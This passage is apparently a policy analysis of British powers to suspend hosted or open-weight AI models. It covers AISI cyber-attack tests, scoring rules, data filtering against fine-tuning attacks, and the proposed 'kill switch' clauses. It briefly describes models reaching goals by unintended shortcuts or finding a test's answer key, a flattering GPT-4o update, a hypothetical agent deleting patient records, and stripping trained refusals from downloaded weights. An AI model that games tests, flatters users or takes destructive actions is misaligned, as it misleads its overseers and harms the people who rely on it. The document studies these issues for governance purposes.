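In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases". An order naming the April checkpoint would not have covered the more capable May checkpoint.

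However, ten attempts is a small sample. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. The doubling alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement, but the success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

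An authority deciding whether to act needs to know whether either checkpoint is dangerous, not which is better, so the uncertainty matters less. Even at the bottom of the range for the April checkpoint, a 7% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. Staff at a real hospital might notice them, and a simulated network cannot fully show how staff would respond.

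### How scoring rules change a result

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on the scoring rule.

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a task 20 times. It succeeds properly eight times, fails eight times, and reaches the goal four times by a shortcut the designers had not intended. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count the shortcuts as failures, 60% if they count them as successes, and 50% if they discard those attempts. An order that applied to any model with a success rate above 50% would cover this one only if the testers counted shortcuts as successes, even though its behaviour is the same in each case.

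In a network attack test, an attempt that used a shortcut should count if the model got in through a weakness that real networks also have, because an attacker could use it too. If the model instead found the test's answer key in a file, the authority learns nothing from the attempt about whether the model could break into a hospital's network. Somebody has to read the logs to decide whether each attempt counts, and the developer will want to see the reasons.

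A minor scoring choice can change a test's result substantially. When Chen and colleagues ran programs written by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 unedited, 10% worked. When they removed the formatting marks around the code, 70% worked, more than the March version's 52%. An authority should therefore publish its scoring rule before it runs a test, or at least report the result under each reasonable rule.

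### What could count as reasonable grounds

The consumer product rules require reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before a suspension, and reasonable grounds to believe that a product is dangerous before a withdrawal. Neither standard requires proof or sets a minimum probability. A new power might well use similar wording.

A simple calculation helps to explain why a short suspension should need less evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm done by suspending a model that turns out to be safe, and *D* the harm that a prompt suspension would prevent if the danger is real. Suspending is the better choice when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *F*, the probability must exceed 10%, and if the two are equal, it must exceed 50%. No court would apply the formula, and nobody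 can measure *D* precisely, but it shows that an authority can justify acting on weaker evidence by making its order shorter or narrower, which reduces *F*.

In the hosted example, the authority might get evidence that the model can break into networks from a single demonstration, a repeated test or a real attack.

A research team might send the authority the logs of a single run in which the model took over a simulated network. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can do this, at least under those conditions. The authority would want to check whether a person helped at a crucial step, whether the test leaked the answer, and whether the developer's classifiers were on. If the classifiers were off, the run shows what the model can do without them, but not what a customer could get from the developer's service.

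This would be reasonable grounds for suspicion, and could support a suspension of network-attack requests for a few days while AISI repeats the test. If the alarm proved false, security teams would have lost one feature for a few days, and ordinary customers would have lost little. A full shutdown on the same evidence would be much more disruptive, because every British product built on the model would stop too. The harm from waiting depends on who else knows the method. If the researchers have told only the authority and the developer, a few days' delay may do little harm, but if the method is already on the internet, attackers can start using it at once. The Fable 5 directive moved immediately from an unpublished jailbreak report to a ban on the whole model, so the evidence was thin and the disruption from a mistake would be large.

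If AISI runs the attack ten times and the model succeeds in three, the plausible range for its true success rate is 7% to 65%, and the authority could reasonably believe that the ability is real. Running the test 100 times would narrow the range to between 21% and 40% if the model succeeded 30 times, but this would rarely change the decision, since even 7% is too high when the target is a hospital. Ten more attempts through the public service, with every classifier on, would be more useful because they would test whether ordinary customers can get the same help.

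A false alarm at this stage would probably come from misjudging what the result means. The model might succeed only in a simulation without defenders, or a rival might already offer the same ability. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April result. If attackers can switch to another model, withdrawing one prevents less harm but disrupts its customers just as much. The authority should compare several models before ordering a long withdrawal, but it could restrict the first one in the meantime, because attackers would otherwise keep a tool that the authority already has good reason to believe works.

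The authority will need even more runs to decide when to restore the model. If all ten attempts against the corrected service fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row, and those would cover only the methods of attack they had thought of. More testing prolongs the disruption, so the authority should decide before the suspension starts how low a rate it will accept.

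An attack carried out with a deployed model would be the best evidence that the danger extends beyond the laboratory, but it may be hard to tell which model was responsible. If criminals broke into a British hospital's network and investigators suspected that they had used a particular model, the hospital's records might show an unusually fast attack without showing what software planned it. The developer's logs could show whether its model was used, if the developer had kept them and was willing to share them.

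If the authority restricts the wrong model, it disrupts British businesses and takes a tool away from defenders, while the criminals carry on using a different one. If it waits until it is certain, the same group may attack another hospital. It could reduce both risks by asking the developer to close the suspected accounts immediately, then ordering a wider restriction if the logs or a simulated repeat of the attack confirm that the model was used.

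The lack of an incident is much weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped many attempts, and a competent intruder can stay hidden in a network for months. An authority that waited for a confirmed attack would be demanding more evidence than a workplace inspector, who can stop a dangerous machine before anyone is hurt.

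## Open-weight models that cannot be called back

An authority that restores a hosted model too early can suspend it again the same day, but it cannot reverse the release of an open-weight model. Publishing the weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For a model that is good at breaking into networks, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

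### What happens once the weights are public

A site that hosts a model's weights, such as Hugging Face, can count the downloads but often doesn't know who made them. Downloaders don't have to report whether they ran the model, deleted it or passed it on.

Some people then upload their own copies, called mirrors, to other pages and sites. Others share the files as torrents, in which users' computers send pieces directly to one another. A torrent has no central server, so an authority can't stop it with an order to one company.

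Users also quantise the model to run it on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality. After Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in 2023, one user ran the largest, 65-billion-weight version on a single data-centre chip. A programmer got a 13-billion-weight version working on a MacBook Pro, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Newer small models also catch up with older large ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match frontier models from a year or less earlier.

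Other users fine-tune the model and post the results under new names, and these versions can multiply quickly. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, at one point hosted at least 50,000 models made to imitate particular real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. These are typically small adaptations of a general image generator, and the figure covers only one kind of adaptation on one site.

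A copy of a model is easy to recognise only if nobody has changed it. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An exact copy has the same hash whatever its name, but a compressed or fine-tuned version has a different one. An order that listed a dangerous model's hashes would therefore cover exact copies hosted elsewhere but not modified versions.

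Finally, someone may run the model on a private machine, with no account and no connection to the developer. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights. A hospital could summarise patients' notes without sending them to an AI company, and no provider could change or retire the model it relied on, though a provider would be equally unable to change or retire a criminal's copy.

### Attempts to take models back

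On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and CyberScoop found that the model was soon easy to get through torrents. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

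Meta asked sites to remove copies on copyright grounds. Its letter to the code-sharing site GitHub, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), was about a single page, llama-dl, which Meta alleged hosted the model or helped people download it. Other users had copied the page, and Meta alleged that most of the copies infringed its rights too. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 pages within about a day. But the network included only copies made through GitHub, so the model was still available by torrent.

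On 31 March someone sent GitHub a reply, the *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), arguing that nobody could own the copyright in a model trained mostly on publicly available material. Even if that argument is wrong, copyright is a poor tool for controlling a dangerous model. Most developers of open-weight models have an even weaker claim than Meta did, because they have given everyone permission to copy the files. An authority would instead need a power based on the danger a model poses.

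Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI. IEEE Spectrum describes the model as particularly implicated in producing AI-generated child sexual abuse images. David Thiel, a Stanford researcher who had found links to child sexual abuse images in a database used to train image generators, called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn. In late August 2024 Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Another researcher had recently asked the company why the model was still public. Runway said only that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained.

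The model stayed available on the same site. In July 2025 the user aki0327 reported on Hugging Face's forum that the original page had vanished, and someone replied with the address of another page with the same content. ZXC172 posted an "archival re-upload", *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and flishh posted a mirror, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which was still up in August 2026. After Runway's decision, anyone who wanted the model could probably find it with a few minutes of searching.

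Hugging Face can disable pages itself. In an earlier dispute over the rights to one of Runway's models, recorded in the thread *Legal issue(s)*, it marked the page as disputed, waited for a formal legal request and reserved the right to disable the page. This suggests the site would take an official order seriously, but not that it would search for copies.

Even a quick withdrawal can come too late. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had by then downloaded it and uploaded it again. The cloud company OctoAI had already put it on its own service under a name taken from the older model on which Microsoft had built it, so an inspector searching OctoAI's list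 for "WizardLM" might have missed it.

Civitai's deletions give a rough measure of how many removed models reappear elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the site announced that it would ban models of real people, and it deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in ten. The true share is probably higher, because the reporter looked at only one other site and volunteers were still uploading. The volunteers gave the models generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them.

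Civitai had also given its users notice, and they used the time to save what they could. Consumer product rules normally require ten days' warning of a recall. If news of a planned order against an open-weight model leaked, ten days would be plenty of time to make more copies.

### Safeguards inside the weights

The only safeguards that come with an open-weight model are those in its weights. These are usually refusals that the developer trained into the model, and people who have the weights can often remove them easily. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models' hacking ability.

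In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. (Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, is not the Joe O'Brien who led the work on deployment corrections.) They focused on biology relevant to weapons, and used questions that are harmless in themselves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

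The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched every document for listed words, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the text with very little computing. A small AI classifier then read the rest and judged whether each document was about the dangerous subject or merely used some of the same words. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model did. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the documents.

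They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subject but scored as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

Next, the researchers tried to teach their own models the missing material by training them on 24,453 documents about it, adjusting the weights in 10,000 steps over about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models were still resistant at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One earlier safeguard, which disrupts a finished model's handling of dangerous topics, broke down quickly even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that adapted such a model for its own work could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The same encyclopedia training did not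 give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

The researchers doubt that this is enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone who can manage that can probably run it for longer. Good training material may be harder to get, since the documents and test questions the researchers used cost over $200,000 to make. That would put off a hobbyist but not a government or a rich criminal group.

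A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool or that a user supplies. Combining the filter with the older safeguard helped with this, but every combination failed when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the model further. Their models were small, and weaker than other open-weight models of similar size, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on frontier models.

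Filtering would probably work less well against hacking. The researchers suspect that it suits precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text, not broad tendencies such as toxicity. Breaking into networks requires programming, knowledge of how computers are set up, and the ability to follow a long plan. Ordinary programmers want a model with all of these abilities, so a filter strict enough to remove them might leave a model that few people would use. Filtering also has to happen before training, so in the downloadable example, where testers discover the danger after release, it could only make the developer's next model safer.

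### What an authority could still order

If Parliament created the powers, an authority could still do several things about the downloadable example.

| Order | Who or what it would probably reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites remove the model | The original page, exact copies, and most people who might download it casually | Torrents, altered or renamed copies, and everyone who already has the files |
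| UK cloud companies stop hosting it and UK businesses stop using it | Public services built on the model, and nearly all law-abiding companies | Private machines, servers abroad, and criminals |
| The developer and the sites warn known users | People who registered or left contact details | Anonymous users, and anyone who got the files from a mirror |
| The developer releases no further versions | Everyone who would have moved to that developer's next version | Versions that other people make, and other developers' models |

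Delisting might work somewhat better for a frontier model than it did for Civitai's image generators. The files of the largest language models are far larger, so fewer people can store or mirror them. A site could find exact copies by their hashes within a day or so. But anyone determined enough could still get the model if even one mirror survived.

Cloud companies matter because the most capable open-weight models need data-centre machines. A company that sells access to a model knows which one it is running and could stop at once, but one that only rents out machines usually doesn't know what its customers run on them. In either case, customers could switch to a foreign host. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a foreign host charged similar prices,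 a British ban would add little to a criminal's costs.

In this example, a ban on commercial use would affect the most companies for the least benefit, because the companies that obeyed it wouldn't be the ones attacking hospitals. But the same ban could be very effective if an open-weight model tended to delete files when it ran as an agent. Most of the harm would then come from businesses using the model in good faith, and they would have every reason to stop.

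Warning users has a similar limit, because only honest users would be likely to switch to a safer version. In the downloadable example, warning the likely victims would be more useful, so that hospitals could repair the weaknesses that the model exploits.

Stopping the release of further versions would do nothing about existing copies, but it could prevent the problem from getting worse, particularly if the next version was much better at attacks. The UK could order a British developer to stop. The developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are Chinese, and they would have little reason to obey a British order unless they wanted to keep British customers for their hosted services.

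### How long withdrawing a hosted model would help

Open-weight models also limit what an authority can achieve by withdrawing a hosted model. Attackers who lose access to it can wait for an open-weight model that is just as capable.

On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed a hosted model with a similar score by 3.4 months.

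On AISI's short tests of separate hacking skills, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, including "The Last Ones", it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tests and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulated networks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used fewer of these tests. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing body, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

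The gap may have stopped closing. On 16 October Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. This suggests that the four-month figure is at the low end for hacking, but it doesn't show that the gap has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

Suppose a hosted model is withdrawn *t* months after its release, and an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability comes out *L* months after the hosted model's release. If attackers switch to the open-weight model as soon as it appears, withdrawal denies them the ability for *L* − *t* months, or not at all if *t* is greater than *L*.

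| Assumed lag (*L*) | Withdrawn at release | Withdrawn after three months | Withdrawn after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's general average; AISI's short tests) | 4 months | 1 month | None |
| 7 months (AISI's simulated networks; top of Epoch AI's range for hacking) | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 10 months (top of AISI's range for 2025) | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |

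In the hosted example, testers discover the danger three months after release. On the 2026 estimates, withdrawing the model then would deny attackers the ability for one to four months.

These figures assume that no other hosted model has the same ability, that the withdrawal is worldwide, that nobody has stolen the weights, and that open-weight developers keep publishing at the same pace. The lag in average scores also may not apply to a particular ability. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If that jump is hard to copy, withdrawal could remain effective for longer. Withdrawal might also slow open-weight developers if they had been training their models on the hosted model's answers (distillation).

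The table may also be too pessimistic because AISI counted back from an open-weight model to an earlier hosted model of similar ability. An authority needs to know how long after a hosted model's release an open-weight model will match it, and that delay can be longer because new models arrive in jumps. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored slightly less, 148.2, in January 2026, and its successor K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April with 151.6. Counting forward from GPT-5 to K2.6 gives a delay of more than eight months, while counting back from K2.6 to Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted model with a slightly higher score, gives only five. The margins of error are wide enough that K2.5 may already have matched GPT-5, in which case the delay was just under six months.

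A delay of a few months is worth having if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare before today's most advanced hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. A hospital that repaired its systems in that time would be safer, but without repairs it would face the same attack a few months later, and nobody could switch off the model used to carry it out.

### Whether control has to come before publication

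Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders more than attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Open weights also let outside researchers study models closely, and some of AISI's safety research depends on such access.

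Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks Delangue overstates the case. He argues that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Research by Epoch AI published on 29 October gives him some support. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw in the browser, the repair code becomes public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. In theory a defender could use the same model to find the flaw first, but users still have to wait for the update.

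Delangue's example is convincing for a company with Hugging Face's expertise, but less so for a hospital with a small IT department. The model's weights will still be circulating long after the hospital's current staff have left.

If a published model can't be recalled, one alternative is for developers to keep control of the model until it has proved safe. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers of frontier models keep control over access, and take particular care when partner organisations hold the weights. Papadatos goes further, saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

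Hosted models usually have a dangerous ability months before open-weight models do. This is a reason to think publication adds less danger than it seems to, but the safeguards on hosted models weaken it. A criminal using a hosted model has to get past its classifiers and risks losing the account, while one who downloads a model can make as many attempts as the machine allows.

The practical objection is harder to answer, because Britain can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. If only British and American developers held back, British users would download Chinese models instead. Even the American government has been reluctant to act on open-weight models, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models has reportedly left them out so far.

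Developers could still reduce the risk by hosting a model for a while before they publish its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model before that date, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well below the newest frontier models at hacking. If the tests had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. But its plan left only 11 days for testing, and in the example of the downloadable model, nobody discovers the danger for three months.

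## Proposals for a UK power and the government's objections

AISI had 11 days to test Kimi K3 under Moonshot's timetable, but British ministers had no power to stop the release or order any action afterwards, even if the results had been alarming. In 2026 some MPs and peers tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to create a power to act after a model's release.

Ministers had designed the Bill to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which make organisations such as power companies and hospitals protect the computer systems they rely on. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records a minister telling MPs in February that Part 3 would let ministers add sectors and write new security regulations, and that Part 4 would let them issue directions for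 national security. In the same session, the government proposed that Ofcom should regulate medium and large data centres that serve other companies, and very large ones that companies run for themselves.

### Alex Sobel's new clause 12

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed the first shutdown power. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent sponsored it with him. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow ministers to make regulations under Part 3 containing "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. Ministers would not have these powers in an emergency unless they had already made the regulations.

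The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the following three conditions hold:

1. There is a "security or operational compromise" of one or more of the computer systems behind essential activities.
2. The use or operation of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys has caused the compromise or contributed to it. The AI need not have acted on its own, so an attack that a criminal directed would count.
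3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

The first condition seems to require that something has already gone wrong, whereas under the consumer product rules an authority can suspend a product merely because it suspects a breach. However, the Bill defines a compromise broadly, to include unauthorised access to a system as well as "anything which enables such access". A minister could argue that an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's software is already a compromise, even if nobody has exploited it. The second condition would still be a problem, because the AI system's use must have helped to cause the compromise. A model that found such a flaw and gave the details to a criminal might meet this condition, but one that testers had only seen break into a simulated network would not.

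A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This condition is less demanding than its name suggests, because a risk can meet it without putting anyone in danger of dying. For example, an attack that put the booking systems of many hospitals out of action for a week could qualify, though an attack on one hospital might not be large enough.

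Parliament would get a report giving the reasons for a direction within seven days of the minister issuing it, and the minister would have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would need to approve the direction. It would have no end date, whereas a suspension notice for a medical device lasts at most six months. The clause makes no exception for secret material, so a minister might have to choose between explaining the decision properly and keeping an unfixed flaw secret from attackers.

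The regulations would require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could resume. These provisions are sensible. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in one evening because it controlled the service, but a data centre operator often controls much less. In many centres, customers install and run their own machines, and the operator supplies the building, power and cooling. An exercise would at least show whether the operator could find one customer's AI system and turn it off without shutting down the others.

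If it could not, the minister might have to shut down the whole building, which could also hold the records of banks and hospitals. When the Commons debated the clause on 16 June, Sobel quoted the government's description of data centres as underpinning "almost all economic activity", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In the same debate, Chi Onwurah cited an estimate by the competition regulator that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Shutting one of their centres to stop an attack on essential services could disrupt those services on a large scale. The clause does not expressly require a shutdown to be necessary or proportionate.

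The High Court would become involved only after officials had acted. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the regulations, or was about to, officials could themselves close premises or turn systems off. They would then have to give the operator written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable, and tell it that it could apply to the court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. The proposed text requires notice only of "action taken", although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the government would have to warn operators of a proposed shutdown so that they could challenge it. Only the operator or provider could apply to the court under the proposal, so a hospital that depended on the system would have to find another legal route.

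### Lord Clement-Jones's version

The Commons did not add Sobel's clause to the Bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then tabled his own version with Baroness Kidron. He had told the Lords in January that Britain needed "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that supporters of this version see it as a "vital safety net".

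His clause, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), keeps the three conditions, the seven-day report, the exercises and the role of the court. The main change is that it also covers any "AI provider", meaning anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale, whereas Sobel's clause puts duties only on data centre operators. A system meets the scale test if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to operators of essential services. A frontier developer with a popular chatbot would therefore be an AI provider even if it owned no data centre in the UK.

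The Lords version also sets penalties, which Sobel's did not. A person who broke the regulations could face up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. A court cannot imprison a company, and the clause, unlike the consumer product rules, does not expressly make directors liable for their company's offences.

The safeguards contain two cross-referencing errors. The duty to give written reasons applies when officials use "powers under subsection (6)", but in this version subsection (6) contains the penalties, and the powers to close premises have moved to subsection (7). The reference to the court application is wrong in the same way. Parliament's drafters could easily correct both, but as printed, the clause would leave the right to reasons unclear.

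A more serious weakness in both versions is that they only let ministers direct a shutdown. The US government ended the Fable 5 suspension after Anthropic added one classifier, and OpenAI replaced its flattering GPT-4o update with an earlier checkpoint. Under either clause, ministers could use "any other action necessary" only against a person they believed to be breaking the regulations, so they could not start by ordering a cooperative developer to block network-attack requests and keep the rest of the service running. They might get the same result by threatening a shutdown, but the developer would then be negotiating conditions that no law had set out.

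### The shutdown clauses applied to the two examples

In the hosted example, neither clause would apply on the day testers discover the danger, because nobody has yet used the model to compromise anything. If criminals disabled several hospital networks a week later, and the developer's logs showed that they had used its model to plan the attack, a minister could then have reasonable grounds on all three conditions.

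Sobel's clause would still do little, because the developer's servers are abroad. If a cloud company also served the model from a data centre near London, the minister could have that copy turned off, but the company could answer British requests from Ireland instead. Shutting down British servers would achieve more if the developer could not move the work elsewhere quickly, for example because it lacked spare servers.

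Clement-Jones's clause would let the minister give orders directly to the developer, but it does not specify whether the developer would have to shut the model down worldwide or only for British users. A worldwide order would do the most to protect British hospitals, but the developer's own government might object, and British officials could not enforce the order by closing premises in California. An order limited to Britain would be easier to obey, but attackers in other countries could still use the model. The developer would have more reason to comply if it had staff, offices and paying customers in Britain.

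In the downloadable example, some people run copies of the model in British data centres. Sobel's clause might not cover all of these copies, because it applies only to AI systems "made available to" a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. A criminal who rents a machine and runs a private copy has not made it available to anyone. On a literal reading, the minister could not act against that copy, even if it was being used to attack hospitals from within the UK. The Lords version partly solves this problem, because an emergency can also arise from any AI system "operating from data centres". The minister could then shut down the data centre, but would first need to know which one the criminal was using.

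This gap also weakens an argument by Andrea Miotti, one of Sobel's main supporters, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. He says the clause would help if attackers were using British data centres, or if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in Britain. Data centres used for training would have to install equipment and hold exercises, but a model still in training would not meet the clause's definition because it is not available to the public. Miotti's broader point, that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI if it can’t pull the plug", is a good reason to have some power over British data centres, but the clause would need redrafting to provide it.

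### Why the government refused

The government rejected the shutdown power in September 2026. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister handling the Bill in the Lords, explained its position in Grand Committee, where peers examine a bill in detail, and the government issued a statement on 11 September. Its two main reasons were that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, and that the Bill should regulate critical organisations.

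The first reason is correct about both examples, where the attacks could come from abroad. It is much less convincing when the harm comes from using the model in Britain. Suppose a hosted agent, after an update, starts deleting patient records while tidying hospital files. Stopping British hospitals from using it would end nearly all the danger to British patients, whatever happened in other countries. Parliament has accepted partial protection in other areas. Courts can order internet providers to block websites that remain available abroad, and ministers had Huawei equipment removed from British networks without expecting other countries to do the same.

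The objection also assumes that a British order would not affect the developer's behaviour elsewhere, but the developer might correct the fault worldwide. This is plausible for a small change, such as a stricter classifier, though nobody has tested it with a British order. Britain's influence would be weakest if the developer had few customers in Britain or its own government told it not to comply.

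In an earlier debate among peers on superintelligent AI, recorded by Westminster Brief, one speaker thought that the United States would not regulate AI development under President Trump and would probably obstruct others. The speaker was therefore pessimistic about an international moratorium and wanted Britain to act alone through existing institutions such as AISI. This approach suits testing and domestic safeguards better than a shutdown, because AISI can test a foreign model from London but cannot turn it off.

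The government's second reason is about the Bill's purpose. The NIS Regulations put duties on organisations whose failure would hurt the public, and those duties apply whatever causes the failure. A hospital that repairs its systems and separates its networks is better protected against attacks using any model, including one that criminals have downloaded. In the downloadable example, this is the only lasting protection. This approach also means a minister doesn't have to decide in a hurry which of several models an attacker used.

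But protecting hospitals takes time, and a suspension is meant to provide some. Open-weight models trail hosted ones at hacking by several months, so withdrawing a hosted model could give hospitals part of that time to repair their systems. Regulating hospitals is therefore compatible with a power to suspend models. The government's argument is better understood as one about which law should contain the power, and it would be stronger if ministers had introduced a frontier AI bill that could contain it, which they had not.

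The government's own amendments also weakened this argument. By early September it had tabled amendments that would extend Part 4 to organisations outside the regulated sectors and to the products of foreign suppliers. In October it added a clause about AI incidents. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and notes that a different department had taken over the Bill. Changes on this scale make it hard to argue that a power over AI systems falls outside the Bill's purpose, although ministers could still say that this particular power was badly designed.

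Kelly reports that technical critics had a different objection, that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" because British firms would still rely on foreign technology. Reducing that reliance would make a shutdown less damaging, since companies with a tested alternative could switch to it, but it would not stop an attack. Less reliance would also help when a foreign government withdraws a model, as Washington did in June. Onwurah told MPs that this decision showed how foreign interests could disrupt Britain's digital public services. A hospital could arrange a fallback much sooner than Britain could build a rival to the leading models, which would take years.

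Supporters could answer many of the practical objections by revising the clause to allow suspension on evidence of a dangerous ability, require the minister to choose the least disruptive measure that would work, and set an end date. The UK would still lack control over foreign servers and existing copies.

Having no dedicated power also carries a risk. According to Hansard, a peer told the Lords in June that the US government had "used the legislation that was available to them" to cut off Anthropic's models. That legislation contained no procedure for assessing a jailbreak or agreeing how to restore the service. In a similar emergency, British ministers would also have to improvise, using laws that give them less control over the developer.

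### What Part 4 of the Bill would allow

Part 4 comes closer to a power over deployed models than readers might expect from the argument about shutdown. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out a government proposal for "vendor-related directions". The proposed power resembles the one ministers used against Huawei, but it would apply far beyond telecoms.

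The minister would first need regulations specifying which organisations could receive these directions. Each would have to be already regulated under Part 3, carry on an activity that the minister considers essential to the economy or daily life, or supply goods or services without which such an activity would be at risk of disruption. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations. In an urgent case, the regulations could take effect immediately but would lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks.

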